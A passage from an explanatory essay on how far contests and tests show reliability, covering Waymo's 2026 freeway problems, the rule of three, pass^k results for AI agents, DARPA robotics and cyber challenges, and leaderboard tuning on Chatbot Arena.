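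Waymo's data provide evidence about reliability that the DARPA events could not, a count of failures over a known amount of use in real traffic. That evidence applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. The company's comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison. It also does not report fatal crashes separately, because even 271 million miles are too few to show a significant difference. No one sits at the wheel, but a car in a confusing situation can send a request for information to a remote human agent.

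Events in November 2026 showed why the conditions matter. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company's cars were by then using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited repeated incursions like this one when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and the cars had hit nothing, but it also suspended freeway driving in its other markets.

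At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two faults: entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Earlier that month, federal regulators had opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over passing stopped school buses (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). The regulators wanted to know whether a 2025 software recall had fixed the problem (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

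None of this contradicts the crash figures. A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child doesn't raise the crash rate, but most parents would call it a failure. Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they work, but weaker evidence about how they behave around roadworks, police officers and school buses, where a car can do something dangerous many times before anyone is hurt.

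Universities still race driverless cars in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, which began in 2021. Teams use identical cars but different software, and the University of Virginia won at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway in 2024 with a car that reached 171 mph. The US National Science Foundation, which funds some of the research, says that refining the technology at high speed will make driverless cars safer on public roads. The leader of the University of Virginia team argues that a system that works reliably in such extreme conditions has a "buffer" in ordinary street traffic. That is plausible for braking, steering and quick reactions. But Waymo's cars entered closed lanes for reasons other than slow reactions, and racing gives a system little practice in following a police officer's hand signals.

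## How much reliability can one event prove?

When a system gets through an event without failing, its failure rate is probably below some limit. A short calculation gives this limit, which is lower for longer events.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per mile (the reasoning is the same for hours or tasks). Its chance of covering n miles without a failure is exp(−rn). A clean run is unlikely if r is high, so it is evidence against high values of r. Statisticians commonly rule out any value that would have produced so good a result less than 5% of the time. Setting exp(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest failure rate not ruled out is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean miles, an observer can say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most once per 100 miles on average. If the system fails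 once in the n miles, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and if it fails twice, about 6.3.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explains why software has a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A fault in a program is a design mistake that is there from the start, and the same input in the same state triggers it every time. Failures look random because inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order. If each input has the same small chance p of triggering a fault, the chance of getting through n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to exp(−pn).

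The rule therefore works for software only if the test inputs vary as they would in use. Giving a program the same input a thousand times counts as one trial. Similarly, when three Waymo cars running the same software drove into the same closed stretch of freeway in November 2026, the three failures had one cause. A thousand trips without a failure down one quiet street would also be much weaker evidence of reliability than a thousand down different streets.

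The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate. Mechanical parts wear, so 24 hours without a failure at Le Mans are little evidence of how reliable a car will be in its third year on the road. Another assumption is that someone chose the system and the length of the test beforehand. If a team makes ten runs and publishes only the one without failures, that run is much weaker evidence of reliability than 3/n implies.

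### What the 2005 race supports

DARPA published how far every vehicle drove in the 2005 desert race, which is enough to apply the rule of three. Stanley drove 132 miles without a failure, which shows with 95% confidence only that its mean distance between failures was at least 44 miles (132 ÷ 3). A vehicle that failed every 44 miles on average would still complete one such race in twenty without a failure.

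The 23 vehicles drove about 1,112 miles in total, and 18 of them failed, or one per 62 miles. If all had shared that failure rate, each would have finished the 132-mile course with probability exp(−132/62), or about 0.12, so luck alone would have produced two or three finishers on average. The chance of at least one finisher would have been 94%, and the chance of five or more, as in the real race, about 13%.

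Judging the technology by its winner overstates its reliability. The 44-mile figure would be right for a vehicle picked before the start, but the public picked Stanley after it had won. If all 23 vehicles had averaged only 22 miles between failures, there would still have been a 5% chance that at least one would finish. The limit for a winner picked afterwards is therefore 22 miles, and it falls further as the field grows.

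The vehicles were not identical. In the first 30 miles, 14 vehicles failed, one for every 35 miles driven. Over the rest of the course only four failed, one for every 155 miles driven, although DARPA had put the harder obstacles later. Most likely, the weak vehicles dropped out early and left the better ones running.

In the qualifying event, five of the 43 teams completed all three runs. If every vehicle had had the same chance of finishing each run, that chance would have been about 49%, and about 37 teams would have finished at least one run. Only 23 did, so here too some vehicles must have been much better than others. The correlation DARPA found between qualifying and race results supports the same conclusion.

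The nine vehicles that got past 30 miles probably failed less often than the field's average of once every 62 miles. But even a vehicle that failed once every 155 miles on average would finish the course less than half the time.

### Failure rates too low to test

The desert vehicles failed so often that a single race could provide some evidence of their failure rate. A system that rarely fails needs much more testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance,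 which is more than 400,000 times what all the vehicles in DARPA's Urban Challenge drove together. Waymo's driverless cars had almost covered it by mid-2026, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Harder questions require more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. A smaller advantage would take longer to show, and if the cars were 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles.

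The reliability required in aviation is even harder to prove. Butler and Finelli give the example of flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time between failures would have to be about 10 billion hours. One copy would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running side by side would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

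In the same year, the software researchers Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the immediate trigger was a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. According to the 1993 paper, even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

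They preferred to calculate directly the chance that a system will get through its next stretch of use without failing. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the system and watches it run for a time T without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). When t equals T, the chance is one half, so someone who knew nothing about Stanley except its clean race would have given it an even chance of a second. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the same observer would first have to watch the system run for a billion hours without failing.

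The usual practice of finding and fixing faults does not avoid this problem. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so the clean run has to start again. A developer who retrains an AI model after every bad result faces the same difficulty.

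*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding applications but also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### What other evidence can add

Besides the test run, engineers can judge a system by how its makers designed it, how earlier versions behaved and what almost went wrong. This other evidence can reduce the testing needed, but how much depends on how closely it bears on the failure in question.

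In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, prior knowledge counts as failure-free hours credited to the system before the test begins. Someone who wants even odds of a million more hours without failure after a thousand-hour test must credit the system with 999,000 hours in advance. A manufacturer that makes a small change to a proven engine may have grounds for that much credit. Littlewood and Strigini say software developers seldom do, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. A maker's record helps only modestly. If a company's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12.

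Near misses are more promising because they are more common. An observer needs about 96 events of any kind to estimate their rate to within 20%. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, cars that matched human drivers would have 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles, but 96 reported injuries in only 125 million. If a kind of near miss happened every thousand miles, an observer would need only 96,000 miles to see 96 of them.

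It is hard to estimate deaths from near misses. An observer who knows how many near misses human drivers have for each death may not know the ratio for a machine, which makes different mistakes. Waymo's cars, for instance, had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, so an estimate based on their injury crashes and the human ratio would have made them look more dangerous than they were. The same method would make a machine look safer than it was if it seldom had small accidents but occasionally had a terrible one.

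RAND's commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until a great many are on the road. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot schemes, and rules that regulators revise as the evidence comes in.

Some systems can also be tested faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to show that it meets the flight-software standard, while one that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years. But they warn that testers must also work out whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

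### Success once and success every time

AI agents are easier to test in bulk than cars because testers can run many copies at once. For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 84,600 attempts at 100 everyday computer tasks in under four weeks. They tested 19 models with up to five harnesses (another name for scaffolds) and three reasoning-effort settings, giving each combination three attempts at every task. The agents succeeded on 42.9% of single attempts. They succeeded at least once in three attempts 59.9% of the time, but all three times only 26.5% of the time.

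*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to estimate pass^k, the rate at which an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. Testers run each task repeatedly, count the successes, and calculate the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. They then average this share over tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has an estimated pass^2 of (8 × 7)/(10 × 9), or about 62%, on that task.

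As *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes, if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, pass^k is the single-attempt rate raised to the power k. Recent results differ greatly from this. The table compares measured pass^k with the value it would have if every attempt at every task had the same chance of success (last column). It covers ShellBench's everyday tasks, the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), and the customer-service and office-support tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues tested in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026).

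| Tasks | Model | Attempts (k) | Success on one attempt | Success on all k | All k, if every attempt had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 62.5% | 48.8% | 24% |
| Auditing | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Auditing | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Service and support | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Service and support | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.01% |

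Agents repeat their successes much more often than the last column predicts, because they can do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. Claude Opus 5 completed 241 of Li and colleagues' 507 tasks on all 20 attempts. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every attempt at every task, it would probably not have completed any task all 20 times.

Single-attempt success rates can put agents in the wrong order for someone who needs consistency. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 44% of attempts and GLM-5.2 on 29%. But GLM-5.2 succeeded on all eight attempts for 16% of tasks, compared with 13% for GPT-6 Astra. A contest that gave each agent one attempt per task would probably have ranked GPT-6 Astra well ahead.

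Some of the inconsistency evidently comes from tasks that make the agent guess what the task-setter wanted. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what would count as success, the share that an agent running GPT-5 completed on all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Removing randomness helped less reliably. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and when the researchers turned this off in three smaller models, success on all three attempts rose for two and fell for the third. None became consistent.

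These figures also describe one fixed version of an agent. *Bank-World* (2026), a test on banking work, points out that pass^k predicts fresh attempts only if they are independent and the set-up stays the same. If the developer updates the model, the old figure may no longer hold.

### How many tasks a contest would need

For a contest made up of separate tasks, the rule of three gives the number an agent must complete without failure to show that its failure rate is below a given level. The next table shows that number for several failure rates, and the number needed if the organisers allow one failure, both at 95% confidence.

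| Failure rate to be shown | Tasks with no failures | Tasks with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 29 | 46 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be unacceptable where nobody checks its work. Showing an accuracy of 99.9% would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and showing 99.999% would take about 300,000. The tasks must be different from one another and drawn from the work the agent will do. Repeating a task adds much less evidence, because an agent that fails it once will often fail it again. Li and colleagues made 10,140 attempts with Claude Opus 5, 20 on each task, which measured its average success rate about as precisely as 600 independent attempts would have.

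Repetition helps answer a different question, whether an agent can be trusted with one particular job, but this also takes many runs. Twenty successes out of twenty on a task chosen in advance show only that the agent fails it less than about 14% of the time, and eight out of eight show only that it fails less than about 31% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1% on one routine job, a company would need 299 runs without a failure, with the details of the job varying as they do in practice.

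A test with no failures allowed will also reject many good agents. An agent that fails one task in 200 fails half as often as a 1% standard allows, but it has a 22% chance of passing 299 tasks in a row. An agent that fails one in 1,000 has a 74% chance. To pass most good agents, organisers must either set many more tasks and allow some failures, or accept a weaker claim.

Many AI tests are much smaller than this. *Bank-World* has 25 tasks, with eight attempts at each. The best model completed six of them, or 24%, on all eight attempts. If those 25 are a random sample of banking tasks, the true share could be between about 9% and 45%.

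Adding tasks doesn't help if the grading is wrong. In ShellBench, another AI model judged most of the work. Koc and colleagues had people check a sample of its decisions on individual requirements, and the reviewers disagreed with 12 of the 198 passes (6%). If even 1% of an agent's passes were really failures, the results couldn't support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

The organisers must also decide what counts as a failure. One ShellBench task asked the agent to choose a restaurant that suited a group and to name the files that supported the choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 met every requirement. Most of the rest left out a source. The failure rate was therefore 2% if only the choice of restaurant counted, and 74% if every requirement did. The stricter measure matters to users who need to check the agent's reasoning.

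Sometimes an agent fails because the task itself contains an error. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one well-known benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. An agent that did the right thing could fail such a task every time, and a contest that included it would count the organisers' mistake against the agent.

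## Why do contest results fail to carry over to ordinary use?

Even a contest with thousands of tasks and faultless grading measures a failure rate only under its own conditions. Applying that rate elsewhere requires a judgement that the conditions there are similar enough. The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in *Testing – One, Two, Three … Testing!* (1993) that every test of a technology depends on such a judgement. Any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others, and people cannot tell from the data alone which differences matter. Yet they usually treat test data as a view of "a purely technical realm", in Pinch's phrase, which Marres (2020) quotes in *Co-existence or displacement*. Pinch and the sociologist Harry Collins later reduced the problem to one question, "how similar is the test to the actual use?", which UNC Charlotte's *The Naked Launch* reproduces for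 students.

*Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) discusses an early example from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. The United States estimated the accuracy of its long-range missiles by firing them from California to the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. In a nuclear war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, and critics asked whether they would be as accurate on that path. Defenders answered that their calculations allowed for the change, but more shots across the Pacific could not show whether those calculations were correct. MacKenzie concluded that engineers accept such results partly because recognised specialists agree on what counts as adequate testing.

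A critic can always find some difference between a test and ordinary use, so the objection is weak unless the critic also explains how that difference would change the failure rate. Collins and Pinch accept in *The Golem at Large* that nobody disputes that voltmeters and motor cars work, because technology becomes more reliable as people gain experience with it. A new machine has no such record, and outsiders often first see it run at a public contest.

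### A train crash and a burning airliner

In *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988), Collins distinguished experiments from demonstrations. Researchers run an experiment because they don't know the answer, and specialists argue over whether they ran it properly and what the result means. People who stage a demonstration think they know the answer, and they rehearse until they can show it smoothly. Collins argued that a public test can hide doubts that an experiment would expose, because the audience sees the performance but not the arguments behind it. He illustrated this with two crashes from 1984.

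Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved used nuclear fuel by rail in thick steel flasks, which made much of the public uneasy. On 17 July 1984 the board drove a 239-tonne train into one of the flasks at 100 mph. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) reports that the impact threw the flask about 55 metres and that it lost at most half a litre of water. More than 300 reporters and photographers attended, and within a day hundreds of millions of people had seen the crash on television. *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002) quotes the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, telling the cameras that people who doubted the demonstration were "not going to be convinced by anything". A booklet about the crash, found in the National Railway Museum's archive, is titled *The CEGB Proves its Point*.

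The board had good reason to expect success. In *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), a pack for its guests, the Central Electricity Generating Board said it had arranged the crash "to demonstrate its confidence" in the flasks. Its predictions in the pack drew on crash tests in which scale-model flasks had never leaked, and on preliminary calculations that put the peak force at about half of what a flask undergoes in the standard drop test. International rules require flasks to survive that test, a fall of nine metres onto a surface that does not give way, and the board had dropped a full-sized flask in March. On the day of the crash, the locomotive crumpled, which softened the impact. The instruments recorded a peak force of 29 meganewtons, according to Tso and colleagues, about 40% of the 75 meganewtons in the drop test.

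A test does not have to resemble use if it is harsher than use in the respect that matters. Engineers learned more about how well a flask withstands impact from the drop test than from the train crash, because the drop test hit the flask harder, even though the crash was more realistic and more frightening.

The crash also left out some hazards. The board used a purpose-built wagon and took off its wheel assemblies, and Greenpeace objected that such choices could have made the impact milder. The crash did not test the flask's resistance to fire, although the rules require a flask to withstand 30 minutes at 800°C, and the board relied on calculation for that. It also did not test a fall from a high bridge. Engineers visited 77 of the 937 bridges that the flasks crossed and found 55 with structures more than nine metres high. The board's analysts dealt with such hazards by estimating how often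 they would occur. They expected an accident as severe as the staged crash about once in 75,000 years, and thought a fall of more than 20 metres onto rock was far less likely.

These estimates, the drop tests and the model tests came from a four-year, £4 million programme that produced 21 technical papers. This work gave the public much better grounds for trust than the film did. But Marshall had invited viewers to judge by the film, which would have looked the same if the board's fire calculations had been wrong.

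In the other crash, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested an additive meant to stop spilled jet fuel from catching fire. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) recounts how they spent more than four years preparing to crash an old Boeing 720 by remote control on a dry lake in California. Steel posts were to slice open its wings while the cabin stayed intact, in conditions that the FAA considered survivable. The aircraft made 14 preliminary flights with safety pilots on board. On the last flight, on 1 December 1984, its left wing hit the ground too early and the aircraft swung round. One of the posts tore into an engine, and a fireball engulfed the fuselage. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely.

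The FAA gave up its plan to make airlines use the additive, and NASA concluded that the fuel had been ineffective. The additive's supporters argued that it had prevented an even hotter fire. Nobody crashed a second airliner the same way with ordinary fuel, so the film could not show whether they were right. The FAA's decision was still reasonable, because real crashes don't follow a plan either, and an additive that works only when the aircraft lands straight would save few lives. The crash showed that the additive could not be counted on to prevent a large fire, but a single test could not show how often it would help.

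Collins and Pinch use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to mean that technical disputes look simpler to people who see them from far away. Real use can be just as hard to judge, as with the American Patriot missiles that defended Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Early reports gave the Patriots 42 hits out of 45. After more careful inquiries by US agencies, investigators could confidently credit the Patriots with destroying only one or two Scuds. The true number may have been higher, because the investigators counted only what they could establish. Nobody can check whether a test predicted the failures in use unless those failures can be counted.

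### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

DARPA held the final of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California, in June 2015, after the Fukushima nuclear accident had shown the need for machines that could work where people could not. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Operators controlled the robots remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately degraded. Twenty-three teams took part, each with one run a day for two days.

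For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to explain what had gone wrong, and compared their answers with the videos. They belonged to one of the teams, WPI-CMU, so they had a stake in the story, but they also reported their own mistakes. Many of the failures came from small differences between practice and the contest:

- The Korean team KAIST, which won, had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with.
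- The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it came off the rough terrain.
- WPI-CMU had to change settings that had been stable in its own replica of the course, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time.

Atkeson and colleagues had seen the same thing in an earlier DARPA project on walking robots. Behaviours that worked perfectly in the teams' laboratories failed or became erratic on an "identical" set-up at a DARPA site. This is a practical example of Pinch's problem. The engineers had matched the set-ups in the ways they thought of, but they didn't know which other differences mattered until the robots failed.

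Even after extensive testing in simulation and on replica courses, three of the strongest teams had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance. The hardware was also fragile. WPI-CMU's robot, an Atlas humanoid from Boston Dynamics, ran for hours or at most days between failures, and its two electric forearms seldom worked at the same time. The team had still planned to cut the wall with two hands, which was the better method only when both arms worked.

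The operators caused more trouble than the robots. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error, which led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that the robots fell because they moved too fast, as some people had claimed, but hurrying did cause the operators to make mistakes. The operators had practised for months, so a rescue worker with less training would probably have made more mistakes. But an operator at a real disaster might be able to work more slowly than the contest allowed.

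DARPA ranked the teams by the better of their two runs, which, like pass@2, rewarded capability rather than reliability. Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP fell on the first day, though its builders had designed it so that falling would not be a worry, but it got up again and completed every task. On the second day it lost contact with its operators while driving and crashed the car. CHIMP came third on the strength of its first run, so its ranking did not reflect the crash.

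WPI-CMU was the most consistent team. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain in *No Falls, No Resets* that they chose to go slowly and wrote software that froze the robot when it seemed about to topple. On the second day a forearm failed and drove the drill into the wall, which pushed the robot backwards. The software stopped it in time for the operators to recover. The team scored 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days and was the only one to attempt every task without a fall or a physical rescue, but it finished seventh. A buyer who wanted a robot for a contaminated building, where nobody can go in to pick it up, might have preferred WPI-CMU's robot to several that ranked higher.

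Two runs are very little evidence of reliability. WPI-CMU's robot got out of the car all four times it tried at the event, including rehearsals. Even if those tries had been independent, they would rule out only failure rates above about 53%, at 95% confidence. Atkeson and colleagues also judged that none of the robots could have coped with the real Fukushima site.

### What the videos of falls left out

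Most people learned about the contest from videos of robots falling over. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum made a compilation that got 1.4 million views in its first month, ten times as many as a similar one from DARPA. Atkeson and colleagues complained that the public took away only that robots are slow, can't do much and fall down.

A compilation of falls omits the attempts in between, so it gives no failure rate. It also leaves out why the robots fell. On the second day, a robot from the Florida institute IHMC fell when its team had it celebrate, just after it had finished the whole course in a run that earned second place. A viewer would reasonably count that as a failed robot. A compilation of falls also could not show that three robots completed all eight tasks.

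The viewers' impression of the robots' reliability was closer to the truth. Most of the robots performed poorly, and many needed people to rescue them. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that "there is something wrong with robotics", because researchers had released many impressive videos of machines that then did badly in a test the researchers did not control. By leaving out the failures, those videos had made the robots seem more reliable than they were.

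Moving tests out of arenas and into ordinary places only partly solves the problem. Marres studied trials of driverless cars in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry between 2016 and 2018. The organisers wanted to learn how the cars would interact with other road users, but they often closed the streets during tests. They also concentrated on single encounters, such as one between a car and a pedestrian. Marres argues that this left out how people and driverless cars would share a street over time. The location was realistic, but its usual users were absent or behaving as participants in a trial.

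### Rules that suited the machine

The rules of a contest can remove the hardest parts of a job without making the event look less impressive. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, computer programs from eight teams fought one another in simulated combat between F-16 fighter jets. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot by five rounds to none.

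Five wins out of five are decent evidence that the program was better than this pilot at this game. If the rounds were independent, a program with an even chance of winning each one would win all five about 3% of the time. But the game differed from air combat in ways that helped the program. The simulator gave it the exact position and speed of its opponent, which a real aircraft would have to estimate with sensors. The aircraft fought at close range with guns only. The program also won by flying straight at the pilot and firing as they closed, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of a collision. A collision in the simulator means only a lost round, so training there discourages that risk much less than real flying would.

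Later flights included some of these missing conditions. DARPA and the Air Force installed AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 mph. The AI had to follow safety rules that the 2020 simulation had not enforced. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, and DARPA reported that they never had to take over during the dogfights.

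These flights are better evidence than the contest that an AI system can fly a real fighter within safety limits. But DARPA did not publish who won the dogfights, and a couple of dozen flights can't show that serious failures are rare. If 21 flights had no failures, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in seven flights. Even that estimate would be generous, because the engineers kept changing the software between flights.

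### Help from people beside the course

On 19 April 2025, Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots alongside one for people. Twenty-one robots started the 21-kilometre course and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes, averaging about 8 km/h. The race tested the endurance of machines that had mostly appeared in short demonstrations, and the 15 public failures made it hard to present them as more reliable than they were.

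It is less clear what the winner's time measured. People accompanied the robots, and many steered them by remote control. Tiangong Ultra followed a runner who wore a signalling device, so it did not have to find its own way. Teams could also change batteries and, for a time penalty, substitute another robot. Tiangong Ultra fell once. It needed three battery changes, so it averaged about 5 km per battery. That figure would be more useful than the finishing time to someone who wanted a robot to patrol a warehouse overnight.

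The rules permitted this help, and spectators could see the handlers running beside their machines. But most people saw only headlines such as "robot finishes half-marathon," which left out the handlers.

More than 100 teams entered the second race, in April 2026, and the organisers changed the scoring to favour robots that found their own way. A remote-controlled robot from Honor, a Chinese phone maker, crossed the line first in a little over 48 minutes, but the title went to another Honor robot, which navigated by itself and took 50 minutes 26 seconds. That is faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes and more than three times as fast as the previous year's winner.

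The new scoring made the result better evidence of autonomy because teams gained less by steering their robots. Speed also improved enormously. But a winning time is still the best performance of one robot on one morning, on a road that the organisers had cleared and the teams knew in advance. A robot that can outrun any person there may still need a handler when something unexpected, such as a bicycle, blocks its path.

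### Tuning to the leaderboard

Many contests for AI models never end. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site ranks the models by these votes, and developers quote the ranking in their announcements. Visitors keep asking new questions, so a model can't do well just by memorising answers, as it could on a benchmark with fixed questions.

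In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues showed that developers could still tune their models to the Arena. It let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the highest score about two standard errors too high on average.

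Companies also received very different amounts of data from the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while about 30% went to 83 models with downloadable weights combined. To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had become much better at producing the answers that Arena users like, but its score on MMLU, a separate test of general knowledge, did not improve.

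The people who run the Arena disputed parts of this. They argued that private testing was open to all developers and helped them find out which version people preferred, and that learning what users like is a legitimate way to improve a product. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The operators' arguments are reasonable to some extent when the Arena's visitors resemble a model's eventual users, but they don't show that a high rank is evidence that a model gives correct answers or seldom fails.

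Llama 4 is a clear example of a contest entry that differed from the released product. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Maverick model had reached second place on the Arena, but the version ranked there was an "experimental" one that Meta had optimised for conversation. When the site added the version that people could download, it came 32nd. Car makers similarly took specially prepared cars to Le Mans once the trial had become a race.

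### A contest built closer to use

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge avoided several of these problems. It asked teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs that many companies depend on, totalling some 54 million lines of code, and gave these programs to the teams' systems. The systems' task therefore resembled the ordinary work of a software maintainer.

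The scoring also reflected what maintainers need. A system earned points for proving that a flaw existed and more for repairing it, provided the program still worked. Faster submissions earned more points. Inaccurate submissions lowered the score, so a system that submitted many doubtful reports, which maintainers have little time to check, would have done badly.

| Team | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|
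| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | none |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | none |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | none |

Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, about 80%, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They repaired 43 of the 54. They also found 18 previously unreported flaws that the organisers had not planted, and wrote repairs for 11 of those. The average cost was about $152 per task.

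The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could count the ones that every system missed. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that programmers leave by accident. The 18 real flaws do not raise this concern, and finding even one of them was useful to the people who run the software. Nobody knows how many others the systems overlooked, though, so the failure rate for real flaws is unknown. The combined totals also overstate what a maintainer could expect to find, since a maintainer would probably run only one of the seven systems.

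DARPA planned for the systems to be used after the contest. It required the finalists to release them as open source. With ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, it offered another $1.4 million for using the technology in critical software. Trail of Bits released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop.

Adoption has still been slower than the prizes might suggest. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a paper describing a shared framework for running such systems, found that all seven were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because each depended on a cloud set-up that the organisers had provided for the final and that no longer existed. The researchers moved Team Atlanta's winning system onto their framework, where it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight other open-source projects. This is direct evidence that the winner's ability carried over to programs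 outside the contest. A maintainer deciding whether to let such a system repair code unsupervised would also need to know what share of its repairs other maintainers had accepted, and how many of those later caused new faults.

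## What follows when nobody breaks a system offered for attack?

If someone wins a prize for breaking a company's product, the product has a weakness, but if nobody wins, either the product is strong or no able attacker tried hard enough. The company can't tell which from the result alone because, unlike DARPA in its AI Cyber Challenge, it has no list of planted flaws to check the result against.

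### The lock in the window

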